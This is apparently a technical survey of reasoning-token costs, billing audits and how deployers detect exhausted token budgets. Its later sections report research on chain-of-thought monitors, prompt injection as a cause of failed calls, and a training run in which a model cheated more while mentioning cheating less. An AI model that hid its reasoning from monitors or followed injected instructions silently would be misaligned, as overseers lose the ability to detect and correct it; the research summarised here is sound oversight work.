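Random variation in cost between runs matters more for limits on single calls than for monthly budgets, because it largely averages out over many calls. For GPT-5 Mini, the typical variation between runs of the same question was 38% of the average cost. Over 1,000 independent calls of similar expected cost, this variation would typically shift the total by only about 1%. A change in the kind of questions users ask could alter the bill far more.

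### The share of the bill spent on reasoning

Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, calculated reasoning tokens' share of the total cost of a call, which includes input, reasoning and answer. They used average token counts and list prices for models on seven benchmarks. The median share across all runs with reasoning was 94.7%. The share was lower for some strong models. On GPQA Diamond, it was 76.7% for GPT-5.5 at "high" effort and 85.5% at "xhigh".

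These figures describe single questions with short prompts and usually short answers. When an agent resends a long conversation with every call, input can account for most of the cost, as it did on the DeepSWE tasks. Deployers should therefore expect a share near the median for short, hard questions but not for long agent sessions.

Wani and colleagues also propose a score for deciding whether reasoning is worth its cost:

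score = accuracy gained, in percentage points / (tokens with reasoning / tokens without)

They treat a score of 1 as breaking even. Reasoning scored well on AIME and poorly on MMLU-Pro, where answers depend on recalling facts. They acknowledge that the threshold is a convention. It can hide a large increase in token use. If reasoning raises accuracy from 80% to 85% and uses five times as many tokens, the score is exactly 1, but each correct answer takes 4.7 times as many tokens.

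On a test of following instructions, a version of Grok 4.20 without reasoning generated 870,000 output tokens, compared with 48,000 for the version with reasoning. Wani and colleagues suspected a fault such as an endless loop and left the result out of their averages. That makes sense for comparing models in normal operation, but a deployer would have had to pay for those tokens, so averages that omit runaway calls understate what a product costs to run.

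The paper also estimates that open-weight models cost 2 to 26 times less on a company's own machines than through a cloud service. All three of its authors work for Lenovo, which sells such machines, and the estimate assumes that the machines are kept busy.

### Five outcomes of a paid call

In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, cost and accuracy are separate subjects, so the reader can't tell how much of the money bought correct answers. Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, put every call into one of five categories and kept its cost in the total:

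- **Correct:** the response contains a valid final answer, and it is right.
- **Wrong:** the response contains a valid final answer, and it is wrong.
- **No answer, cap reached:** the call exhausted its output cap without giving a valid answer.
- **No answer, other:** the call succeeded technically and stayed within the cap, but gave no valid answer.
- **Provider failure:** the request timed out, hit a rate limit or met another error.

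A response that gives a valid answer before hitting the token cap counts as correct or wrong. This rule separates budget exhaustion from reasoning mistakes, whereas a single accuracy figure combines them.

In his main experiment, Moon tested Claude Sonnet 5 on the 30 problems of AIME 2026. He sent each problem five times with effort set to "high" and five times without an effort setting, always with a cap of 64,000 tokens. For comparison, he sent each problem once to GPT-5.6 Terra and once to Claude Fable 5 at their default effort. He decided how to analyze the results before looking at them.

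| Model and setting | Correct | Average cost per call | Cost per correct answer | Most expensive call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, default | 28 of 30 | $0.023 | $0.025 | $0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, default | 137 of 150 | $0.070 | $0.077 | $0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, "high" | 139 of 150 | $0.080 | $0.087 | $0.59 |
| Claude Fable 5, default | 30 of 30 | $0.216 | $0.216 | $1.99 |

In Moon's session, explicitly setting Sonnet to "high" raised the average cost by about one cent per call, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 2.0 cents. Accuracy rose by 1.3 points, but the interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 4.7, so Moon reports that he detected no difference in accuracy. He warns against inferring that high effort has no benefit.

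The experiment can't support that inference anyway, because "high" is Sonnet 5's documented default, so the two requests asked for the same effort. The 15% difference in cost could be due to chance, to an undocumented difference between the requests, or to timing, since the "high" request went first in each pair. The median costs were almost identical, at 4.2 and 4.1 cents, so most of the difference came from a minority of expensive calls. The result is most useful as a warning that two effort settings that should be equivalent can appear to differ in cost by 15%, even with 150 calls on each side.

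No call in the main experiment reached the cap, but in earlier trials Sonnet's repeated attempts at one problem had included both cheap wrong answers and calls that used the whole cap without answering. Sonnet's calls in the main experiment varied similarly on another problem. At "high", the five calls ranged in cost from $0.0006 to $0.39, a factor of about 600, and only the expensive call was right. With no effort setting, all five calls were wrong and cost $0.0006 each. Nineteen of Sonnet's 300 calls had no reported reasoning tokens, so it probably answered the cheap calls on this problem without reasoning. A deployer who compared only cost per call would have preferred these wrong answers.

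Cost per correct answer also ignores the harm a wrong answer may do. On these figures GPT-5.6 Terra is by far the cheapest choice, but it gave two wrong answers in 30, while Fable gave none. If those rates held, a deployer who loses more than about $2.90 from each wrong answer would do better with Fable. That threshold is uncertain, because 30 problems are too few to establish the error rates and one call accounted for 31% of Fable's total cost.

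### Three ways to audit the count

All of these measurements rely on token counts that the providers reported. A deployer can count the tokens in a visible answer, at least roughly, but has no independent record of hidden reasoning. Researchers have proposed several ways for an outside auditor to check the count.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoIn*, designed a system in which the provider commits to its hidden reasoning without revealing most of it. The audit has two parts:

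1. The provider divides the reasoning into blocks and converts each token and block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then computes a hash of each token's embeddings, a short code that changes if the data change. It combines the hashes in pairs until only one remains, and gives that one to the auditor. The provider can't alter or add tokens afterwards without changing this final hash. The auditor asks for a sample of tokens and checks that they match it.
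2. Two small neural networks score the sampled blocks. One judges whether the tokens belong in their block, and the other whether the block is relevant to the answer. This part is meant to catch a provider that pads the reasoning with cheap filler before committing to it.

CoIn detected up to 94.7% of the inflated counts in its paper's tests, but 40.1% when only 10% of the tokens were fake. The method depends on the provider to submit the reasoning the model actually generated, because the auditor never sees the model run.

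*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), from an overlapping group, introduces PALACE, a method for auditing a response without needing any of the reasoning behind it. PALACE uses small language models trained to predict the number of reasoning tokens from a prompt and its answer. The auditor flags a bill that is far from the prediction. The provider has to supply the training examples, and the auditor has to trust their token counts.

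PALACE's predictions are rough. One version came within 33% of the true count on 88% of general questions, but on only 64% of mathematics questions, 60% of medical ones and 58% of programming ones. Better training could improve these figures only to a limited extent, because the same model can use several times as many tokens on one attempt at a question as on another. Errors partly cancel over many calls, and the same version's error in the total count was between about 5% and 17%, depending on the subject. PALACE is therefore better suited to checking a month's bill than a single call.

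The third proposal, from *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025), is a statistical test for overcharging when the auditor can see the text. A provider can overstate the token count even then, because a model can build the same text from different tokens. "Tangier, Morocco" might be four tokens, or six if the provider claims that the model wrote "Morocco" in three pieces.

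For each response, the auditor uses the model's own probabilities to estimate how many tokens it would normally use for that text, and subtracts the estimate from the reported count. The difference, *E*, updates a running measure of evidence, *M*, which starts at 1:

new *M* = old *M* × (1 + λ*E*)

The constant λ sets how strongly the test reacts. If the provider is honest, *E* averages zero, *M* has no tendency to grow, and the chance that *M* ever passes 20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor therefore flags the provider if *M* passes 20. With λ at 0.01, a provider that adds 30 tokens to every response multiplies *M* by 1.3 each time, and *M* passes 20 on the twelfth response. In experiments with open-weight models, the test detected dishonest reporting within about 70 responses.

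The auditor needs the model's probabilities for each next token, which anyone can compute for an open-weight model. For a closed model, the provider would have to grant access to them, perhaps because a regulator required it. The auditor also can't use the test on reasoning they aren't allowed to read.

### How a dishonest provider could pass

In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) defeated all three audits. They argue that the audits are vulnerable for the same reason: the provider supplies or influences the evidence and can usually test a false report before submitting it.

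The simplest attack on CoIn was to copy real blocks of reasoning and submit them several times. The copies are relevant to the answer because the originals are. The table shows how much a provider could add on average before CoIn flagged it, first with exact copies and then with a few tokens changed in each copy to get past a check for duplicates.

| Added to the reasoning | Exact copies | Altered copies |
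|---|---|---|
| Random blocks | 549.9% | 536.8% |
| The whole reasoning, repeatedly | 1,469.0% | 687.0% |
| The block that CoIn scored highest, repeatedly | 1,004.0% | 984.8% |

A 1,469% increase would turn an honest $100 charge for reasoning into $1,569. This figure assumes that CoIn's auditor skips the easy check for exact duplicates. With that check, the strongest attack still raised the token count by 984.8%. The test responses had only two to seven blocks of 256 tokens, and shorter reasoning generally allowed larger percentage increases, so the result may overstate the percentage a provider could add to reasoning of 20,000 tokens.

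PALACE checks a bill by comparing it with its own prediction of the token count, so Hoque and colleagues looked for ways to raise that prediction. Adding the word "boxed" to the end of an answer raised it by an average of 82 tokens, and rewriting the answer at greater length raised it by 30%. The largest increase, 247%, required the provider to tamper with the training data by putting "Think harder" at the start of some answers and giving those answers falsely high token counts. PALACE then predicted long reasoning whenever it saw the phrase. A provider could add as many tokens to its bill as an attack adds to the prediction without looking more suspicious. If the auditor obtained training data from elsewhere, the tampering would fail, but rewriting the answers would still work.

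The statistical test failed because small undercharges can mask large overcharges. In the strongest attack, the provider added 10,000 tokens to every tenth response and subtracted 41 from each of the others. Over 1,000 responses, this raised the total by 50.85% without triggering the test.

This is possible because the formula updates *M* by multiplication. With λ at 0.01, each undercharge of 41 tokens multiplies *M* by 0.59, so nine of them reduce it to less than 1% of its earlier value. The overcharge of 10,000 tokens then multiplies *M* by 101, which brings it back to about 88% of its earlier value. The provider has gained 9,631 tokens overall, but the evidence against it is weaker because *M* is lower than when it began.

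A much simpler check, comparing the claimed token count with the number of characters in the text, would probably catch this attack. The figures imply an honest average of about 1,900 tokens per response, or roughly 7,600 characters in English. A token normally covers at least one character, so the provider could not plausibly claim nearly 11,900 tokens for a text of that length. A milder attack, which added 2,000 tokens to every other response, also escaped the statistical test and would pass this check too.

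The papers on CoIn, PALACE and the statistical test, and on attacks against these methods, show what a dishonest provider could do, but none shows that any provider overcharges. The researchers simulated the dishonest bills using public datasets and open-weight models.

### Evidence that the provider does not control

Hoque and colleagues tried repairs to the existing audits. In one, CoIn's auditor waits until the provider has committed to the reasoning before choosing its scoring network. Fabricated blocks that passed 73% of the time against a known network passed at most 28% of the time against others. This makes cheating harder, but the auditor still can't tell whether a plausible block came from the model. The paper therefore recommends three stronger kinds of evidence, but doesn't implement any of them.

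The first is trusted hardware, a part of a processor that the provider can't tamper with. It could count the tokens and sign a receipt, which would settle disputes over visible text. For hidden reasoning, the hardware would also have to run the model, or at least confirm that the model ran. Otherwise the provider could feed it padded text and get a valid receipt. The deployer would also have to trust the hardware's maker.

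The second is a cryptographic proof that the provider ran the stated model and generated the stated tokens. Such proofs take a lot of computation, so checking every call would be expensive. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes an audit of this type and notes that a provider gains from cheating only if it cheats on a meaningful share of requests. Checking a random sample is therefore enough. If a provider inflated the bill for 5% of calls, an auditor who checked 100 at random would have a 99.4% chance of finding at least one inflated bill.

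The third is for an independent party to run the same requests again. This requires access to the model, and the reasoning will differ in length unless the second run reproduces the same random choices, so one repeated call would prove little. With the variation that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-5 Mini, an auditor would need roughly 225 calls on each side for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% overcharge.

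Receipts can help establish which calls a bill covers. When an agent makes its calls through a broker, the bill may count one genuine call twice and leave out another. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents TokenProv, a system that links each charge to a signed record of the request and the provider's acceptance of it. With signed receipts from the provider, TokenProv added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request and had little effect on the number of requests a service could handle. However, a signature proves only who reported a token count, not that the count is correct.

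### Accurate counts of unnecessary tokens

An accurate count would not have helped the developer whose search for a URL used 63,853 reasoning tokens. If the model generated them, the charge was correct. Hoque and colleagues exclude such cases from their study because they concern efficiency rather than honesty.

The distinction is less clear if a provider makes its model write more than it otherwise would. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one behind the price comparisons) tested five ways of doing this, including a hidden instruction added to every request. Each made the average response more than ten times as long, while accuracy fell by an average of only 1.9 percentage points. The user would see a long, correct answer and an accurate token count.

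To detect services that stretch their answers, one audit sent each question twice, once unchanged and once with an added request that encourages a longer answer. A normal service gives a much longer answer to the second version, but a service that is already stretching its answers has less room to lengthen them, so its second answer is only slightly longer. On four open-weight models, the audit wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of normal services.

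They then tried it on 15 commercial services and flagged seven. If the error rate from the experiments carried over, false alarms would be unlikely to account for so many. But the definition covers any undisclosed change that lengthens the output, even one meant to improve the answers, such as a hidden instruction to explain things thoroughly. The result is therefore evidence that some services lengthen their answers, but it provides little evidence of why. The paper also cites an earlier audit of gateways, companies that resell access to other providers' models, which found billing deviations of up to 62.8%.

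The two-request audit assumes that the user can see every billed output token, so it can't show whether a provider lengthens hidden reasoning.

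## What deployers can oversee when the reasoning is hidden

The deployer of a closed model sees the answer, the token count, the time taken and perhaps a summary of the reasoning. If the model uses up its token budget on reasoning, there is no answer to see. The deployer can work out what the failed call cost from an accurate token count, but may have almost no record of why it failed.

*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems while they run, rates monitoring by OpenAI's customers as structurally limited because they get summaries instead of the reasoning. But customers also get a status code with every response, and they can see an agent's tool calls. Response time adds little information beyond the token count, since it mostly rises with that count.

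The deployer may hold a complete copy of the reasoning that it can't read. Anthropic returns the reasoning in encrypted form so that the deployer can send it back with the next request. OpenAI does the same for customers who don't let it store their data. It decrypts the copy in memory, uses it and discards it, according to OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* (2025). For those customers, the encrypted copy may be the only lasting record of the reasoning.

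The second step has exceptions, because a truncated answer may still show how the model understood the request. When the answer is missing, deployers have very little to examine. The Gemini response that NeonByteNomad posted had an empty list where the text should have been, the code for reaching the token cap, and safety ratings that put the risk of harmful content at "negligible". An empty answer would presumably get those ratings whatever the model had been reasoning about.

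### One log, four explanations

A deployer can't tell from such a record why the search for a URL failed. At least four explanations fit the log, and each calls for a different response.

| Possible cause | What the reasoning would contain | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problem | A search through page after page of a badly organised website | Raise the cap |
| Loop | The same check or sentence, repeated | Retry, or change the model |
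| Misread request | An attempt to list every company the group has invested in | Reword the prompt |
| Injected instruction | Work on a task that someone had planted in a web page | Block the page and check what else the model did |

If an injected instruction caused the problem, raising the cap would make it worse by letting the attacker waste more of the deployer's money. Web search was on, so an injected instruction was possible, although the log contains no evidence of one.

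Experiments can narrow down the possible causes. If rewording the prompt stops the failures, the model had probably misread it. The model's search queries would also help, if the provider returns them. But these methods work best on failures that recur, and the amount of reasoning varies so much between attempts that one successful retry proves little.

### Why providers hide the reasoning

The providers' documents mention distillation (a competitor training a model on a stronger model's output), misuse and privacy, mostly in a sentence or two. OpenAI deletes saved reasoning from a conversation when the customer moves it to a less capable model or another organisation, and calls this a safeguard against distillation. Elsewhere it says only that it shows summaries "for safety". Anthropic's stated reason is to prevent misuse, which it doesn't define. It also leaves some passages of reasoning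 out of the summary for safety reasons.

Privacy is OpenAI's reason for encrypting the reasoning of customers who don't want it to keep their data. This explains why OpenAI doesn't store a copy, but not why customers can't read the reasoning about their own requests.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) may offer a better reason for hiding reasoning from customers. According to the paper, a reasoning model learns in training to treat its reasoning as a private space where nothing it writes will be punished. If customers could read the reasoning, the provider would have a commercial motive to make it presentable, and training for that could make it less candid. This conclusion, which OpenAI doesn't draw in the paper, would justify hiding the reasoning from customers while the company itself reads it.

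The argument for disclosing the reasoning is that deployers pay for it, answer to their own users when a product fails, and need the text to find out why. When Google's AI Studio stopped showing Gemini's detailed reasoning, developers protested in a thread titled *Massive Regression*, which drew more than 100 comments. OpenAI's own practice also supports disclosure. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the ability to monitor reasoning an important part of the company's safety strategy, because it lets OpenAI catch misbehaviour in the reasoning. OpenAI's customers don't have the same access to the reasoning of the models they build on.

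Providers could not safely disclose reasoning even if they limited it to failed calls, because a competitor could set a low token cap to make every call fail and then collect the reasoning. A provider would reveal much less if it ran a loop detector on each call that runs out of tokens and reported only whether the reasoning had been repeating itself. None of the three large providers appears to offer this.

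### What a summary adds

OpenAI may require deployers to verify their organisation before they can get reasoning summaries from its latest models. Anthropic uses a different model to summarise the reasoning, and the model that did the reasoning never sees the summary.

In one of OpenAI's examples, the model is asked for the capital of France and answers in six words. The reasoning summary is about 80 words long and describes a simple question, a passing thought about Paris's history and art, and a decision to keep the answer short. It shows how the model interpreted the request, though it doesn't help verify the answer. A summary might therefore have shown whether the URL search had turned into an attempt to list companies.

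Summaries are probably worse at revealing loops. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) warns that a provider's summary may leave out hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. The paper argues this without testing it. If it is right, a summary could omit the signs of a loop that a deployer needs to see. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), a study of how people diagnose faulty reasoning, one participant looked for errors wherever the model repeated itself. Many participants also complained that full reasoning was too long and repetitive, but cutting the repetition to make a summary readable can hide a loop.

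Summaries also omit a lot. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that Claude's hidden reasoning was about five times as long as the summaries. One summary covered only the closing remarks on formatting and none of the mathematics.

A summary can make users more confident without making them more accurate. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) had 559 people solve ten logic problems with a model's help. Those who saw a summary beside the answer trusted the model more than those who saw only the answer, but did about as well on the problems.

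Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic clearly documents whether a summary still arrives when a call runs out of tokens during reasoning. OpenAI's sample code for incomplete responses doesn't request a summary. Anthropic sends summaries while the model is still reasoning, so part of one would probably arrive, but Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* mentions only that the answer may be truncated or missing. A deployer could test a particular model with one cheap call that requests a summary and sets a very low token cap.

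In March 2025, a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, could read Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning steps but got no reply. Each attempt cost five cents and changed no files, according to the post *Claude-3.7-sonnet MAX "thinking" but no response*. The post doesn't establish why the reply was missing.

### How far to trust the raw reasoning

Full access to a model's written reasoning would not settle every case, because that reasoning can differ from the computation that produces the answer. Researchers therefore distinguish faithfulness, whether the text reflects that computation, from monitorability, whether a reader can use the text to detect a particular behaviour. According to *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), Korbak and colleagues argued in July 2025 that monitorability is an excellent tool that developers have by luck and could lose.

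OpenAI tested monitorability with 13 evaluations. In one type, researchers added something, such as a hint, to the prompt and checked whether a second model, the monitor, could tell from the reasoning that the addition had changed the answer. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions and outputs. The paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, rates most models as "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable". Monitors did very poorly on one test of whether a model was telling users what they wanted to hear.

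OpenAI also found that longer reasoning was easier to monitor, but two other results complicate this. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning became less monitorable in most subjects when the model could write longer responses during training. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) tested a model on school arithmetic problems with a known number of steps. On 15-step problems, 0.5% of its correct answers had invalid reasoning, compared with 31.6% on 23-step problems.

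These results are compatible because OpenAI varied how much a trained model reasoned, the 1.5B study changed the training, and the arithmetic study made the problems harder. More reasoning on the same problem gives a monitor more evidence, but a long response may also mean the model can barely solve the problem. When a call exhausts its token budget, length may be even less informative, since a loop of 60,000 tokens gives a monitor no more evidence than its first few repetitions.

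Monitors also judge solutions much better when they are given the correct answer. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 worked solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Eight models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, then checked the solutions for errors. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty solutions caught and the share of sound ones passed, so guessing would score 0.5. The monitors averaged 0.637 without the correct answer and 0.796 with it.

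Most of that gain came from checking the final answer. Giving monitors the correct answer raised the share of errors they caught by 30 percentage points on solutions with wrong answers, but it didn't help on the 24 solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. When Yeadon and colleagues presented a solution's own wrong answer as the correct one, the share of faulty solutions that monitors flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they were given the true answer.

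A call that runs out of tokens while reasoning has no conclusion, so a monitor would have to judge the reasoning alone. For a physics derivation, the score of 0.637 suggests that the monitor would often fail. But it wouldn't need expert judgement to tell apart the four explanations for the URL call. It could detect a loop even if the text bore no relation to the model's internal computation. A misread request would probably show in the first few lines. Unfaithful reasoning matters most when detecting an injected instruction, because a model might follow the instruction without mentioning it.

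Future models may write down less of their reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (September 2026) reposted a TechCrunch article about OpenAI's Astra model. The article reported that a technique called recurrent depth lets the model work outside the usual sequence of written steps. If a model does some of its reasoning this way, even the raw text would be an incomplete record.

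### Agents that stop after acting

An agent can run out of tokens after it has already changed something. Suppose a company asks an agent to cancel a customer's order, refund the payment and email a confirmation. If the agent runs out of tokens after cancelling the order and issuing the refund, the customer gets no confirmation and the company gets no final report.

No published incident report appears to document a case like this outside a simulation. Some of the Qwen runs that filled the context window in *Argo-Bench* may have ended this way, but the simulator scored the consequences without needing a report from the agent. The Cursor failure is a poor match because the agent had changed nothing.

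If Claude reaches its output cap or fills the context window soon after a tool call, the response may end with a placeholder block. This block is empty on the default settings of recent models, but with reasoning summaries turned on, it reads "This part of the response was interrupted before it finished."

Most of an agent's tools run on the deployer's own systems, so the deployer can log every action, and that log is better evidence of what happened than any report the agent writes at the end. But the log can't show what the agent still meant to do. In the example, the company could not tell from the log whether the agent had left the email for last or decided against sending it. Rerunning the whole task might refund the customer twice.

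Several recent Claude models can partly fill this gap by writing short progress updates between tool calls about what they have just found and what they will do next. A deployer can request these updates without requesting a summary of the reasoning. However, the model can skip them, and the runs most likely to exhaust a budget, those at higher effort or with long chains of tool calls, are also the ones where Anthropic says it writes fewer updates.

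Some OpenAI models label each message as commentary or a final answer. OpenAI warns that if a deployer's software loses these labels when it resends the conversation, an interim note the model wrote before acting may be mistaken for its final answer.

A deployer could also ask the interrupted agent what it was doing, since Anthropic allows the conversation to continue from the unfinished turn. OpenAI's tests suggest the reply would be incomplete. Follow-up questions made its models easier to monitor, but the benefit was smaller when the monitor saw only the reply and not the new reasoning behind it.

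### Whether the cures make oversight harder

Lowering the effort setting gives any monitor less reasoning to read, while raising the token cap leaves the reasoning unchanged. OpenAI found that a smaller model at higher effort could often match a large model at low effort and be easier to monitor, though it used more compute. OpenAI calls this kind of sacrifice a "monitorability tax". Deployers who lower the effort setting to save money make the opposite trade, giving up some monitorability. If they can't see the reasoning themselves, the provider's monitor loses that evidence.

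Training a model to reason briefly is a more lasting change, and developers already do it with token penalties, as in Kimi K3 and Inkling. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested the effect on three small open-weight models. Their training methods were a hard cap on length, a target length in the prompt, and a reward for being shorter than other answers to the same problem. With three different target lengths, this made 15 combinations.

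To measure faithfulness, they asked other models to predict how the trained model would answer a related question, first without its reasoning and then with it:

faithfulness = (accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the reasoning raises the predictors' accuracy from 60% to 72%, they gain 12 of the 40 percentage points they were missing, so the score is 30%.

The faithfulness score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations. In most of them, over half of the drop came from the models answering less consistently. Before training, one model predicted diabetes for every patient whose blood glucose was in the diabetic range, and its reasoning gave glucose as the deciding factor. After training, its reasoning still emphasised glucose, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably, and its score on that task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. Shortening the reasoning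 didn't always lower the score. One method cut another model's reasoning by 65% and slightly raised its score.

Monitorability declined less. Lewis-Lim and colleagues planted information about a user's opinions, then checked whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning that this information had swayed the answer. On a scale where 1 is perfect, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below the original, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. In a second test, they added a misleading remark to medical questions, for example that most colleagues favoured a particular wrong option. Most models' scores fell by 0.1 or less, but all three models trained to the shortest target length lost more than 0.2.

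Lewis-Lim and colleagues then looked at the responses that gave the suggested wrong answer. The monitor judged that 40% of these responses from one of those models had ignored the remark, up from 6% before training. For another model, 37% mentioned the remark only as agreeing with a conclusion they presented as based on medical grounds, up from 11%. The loss depended more on how much training had shortened the reasoning than on its final length, so a deployer can't judge the risk from a low token count alone.

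In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) found a smaller decline in a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Another model rated its reasoning from 0 to 4 on legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer), as defined in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). Training for brevity lowered the combined score on GPQA-Diamond from 3.79 to 3.48.

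Anwar and colleagues then rewarded the model for reasoning that made its answer easier to predict. This recovered 56% of the loss on GPQA-Diamond and kept 80% of the token savings, but it recovered only 24% of the loss on AIME. Developers who measure the damage can therefore partly reverse it, but customers of a closed model can't check whether the provider measured it.

Penalising what the reasoning contains appears to be more dangerous than penalising its length. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report. Terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share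 of cheating that the model never mentioned grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start.

Google's training run was small and not part of any production model. Its penalty also discouraged the model from discussing one particular subject, which a length penalty doesn't do. That may be why the models with shortened reasoning still mentioned the user's opinions, which take only a sentence to acknowledge.

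## How deployers can detect and handle exhausted budgets

A deployer who can't read the reasoning can usually still tell whether an answer arrived and whether the model ran out of tokens, using the answer text, the code for why generation stopped, and the token counts. Developers have reported cases in which each of these was misleading, so software should check all three.

### Signals by provider

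| Interface | Normal finish | Ran out of tokens | Blocked or refused | Reasoning count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Responses | `status` "completed" | `status` "incomplete", with the reason "max_output_tokens" | "incomplete", with the content filter as the reason | `reasoning_tokens`, included in `output_tokens` |
| Anthropic Messages | `stop_reason` "end_turn" | "max_tokens" or "model_context_window_exceeded" | "refusal" | `thinking_tokens`, included in `output_tokens` |
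| Google generateContent | `finishReason` "STOP" | "MAX_TOKENS" | "SAFETY" or "RECITATION", among others | `thoughtsTokenCount`, separate from `candidatesTokenCount` |
| Google Interactions | `status` "completed" | "incomplete" or "budget_exceeded" | – | `total_thought_tokens`, separate from `total_output_tokens` |
| vLLM chat completions | `finish_reason` "stop" | "length" | – | Not always reported |

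OpenAI uses the same code whether a response reaches the output cap or fills the context window. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists a separate code for each. Knowing which limit was reached matters because raising the output cap can't help once the context window is full.

OpenAI and Anthropic include reasoning tokens in the output total, while Google reports them separately. One of Google's sample responses has 7 input tokens, 20 output tokens and 22 reasoning tokens, which add up to the stated total of 49. Code written for OpenAI would divide 22 by 20 and calculate that reasoning made up 110% of the output.

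The reported count of reasoning tokens can also be wrong. In *Why are reasoning_tokens for openai/gpt-oss-120b-maas always returned as 0?*, a developer using Google's hosted version of gpt-oss-120b showed the problem by sending the same request at "low" and "high" effort. Deployers therefore can't take a zero as proof that the model answered without reasoning.

vLLM, widely used software for running open-weight models, gives its operator more control. According to vLLM's *Reasoning Outputs*, the server returns the reasoning and the answer in separate fields, and for some models it can enforce a strict thinking budget. When the reasoning reaches that budget, the server inserts the marker that closes it, optionally after a sentence telling the model to answer now. With a budget of 12,000 tokens and an output cap of 16,000, the answer gets nearly 4,000 tokens however long the model would have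 reasoned.

An operator should test that the budget works. A reply in *thinking_token_budget silently ignored when passed via extra_args in vLLM 0.18.0* explains that this version had no such feature, so it accepted the setting but ignored it. A simple test is to set a budget of 10 tokens and check that the reasoning stops there.

### Why "success" and "completed" are not enough

An HTTP status code of 200 (success) shows only that the provider processed the request. Anthropic returns it for truncated responses and refusals, so software that checks only for HTTP errors will miss both.

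The provider's status is more informative but can also mislead. In *Silent failure when hitting max_output_tokens limit in Responses API*, a developer's chat program received reasoning events from OpenAI but never any answer text. Sometimes OpenAI sent an event marking the response as completed, and sometimes the connection dropped. The stalled responses always had exactly 2,048 output tokens, and raising the output token cap fixed the problem. The developer had not knowingly set the original cap, and another user suspected that it came from a saved prompt.

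When Anthropic streams a response, it sends the stop reason and the reasoning token count only near the end, so a program that loses the connection before then gets neither. The program should treat every response as unfinished until the final event arrives.

A response can also be empty when the model stops normally. Claude sometimes ends its turn after two or three tokens with no content, typically after a tool has returned a result. Anthropic attributes this to how the deployer has arranged the conversation, for example by adding text right after each tool result, so a larger token budget would not help.

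An API can also report that a response reached its token limit when it did not. In *finishReason" : "MAX_TOKENS*, a Google forum thread, Yasar_Arafath reported a Gemini response that had supposedly reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, although the log showed 25,090 input tokens and no output. Google staff later wrote that they had resolved the issue. Other users continued to report empty responses, but at least two of these look like real exhaustion. One had used 3,071 reasoning tokens under a cap of 3,072, and another had used 65,535.

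### A decision procedure

Software can put four questions to every response, in this order:

1. **Is there answer text?** The program should look only in the answer field and ignore spaces and line breaks, because one Gemini response in the same thread consisted of whitespace repeated up to the limit. Progress notes don't count as an answer. A tool call without text is normal, and the program should handle it separately.
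2. **Did the call stop naturally?** The program should accept a short list of codes for a normal finish and treat every other code, including an unfamiliar or missing one, as unfinished.
3. **Does the answer parse?** If the answer should be structured data, the program should check that it is valid and contains every required field. For prose or a list, the prompt can ask for a fixed closing line. The GPT-5 answer that broke off at "Jail: A small room" with the status "completed" would have failed this check.
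4. **What share of the tokens was reasoning?** The program should divide the reasoning tokens by all generated tokens, adding the two counts first for Google. It should also compare the total with the cap.

Question 1 can give the wrong result when the server doesn't separate reasoning from answer. *Thinking Token limit setting* includes a vLLM response that was cut off mid-reasoning at exactly 100 tokens. The reasoning field was empty, and the unfinished reasoning was in the answer field. *Reasoning*, a guide from Together AI, which hosts open-weight models, notes that DeepSeek-R1 always puts its reasoning in the answer field, between markers. A program that doesn't also check the stop code could show a user half a page of working as if it were the answer.

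Together, the answers narrow down the cause.

| Answer text | Stop code | Tokens | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Limit | Near the cap, almost all reasoning | Budget exhaustion | Raise the cap or lower the effort |
| Partial | Limit | Near the cap | Truncated answer | Raise the cap, or ask for the rest |
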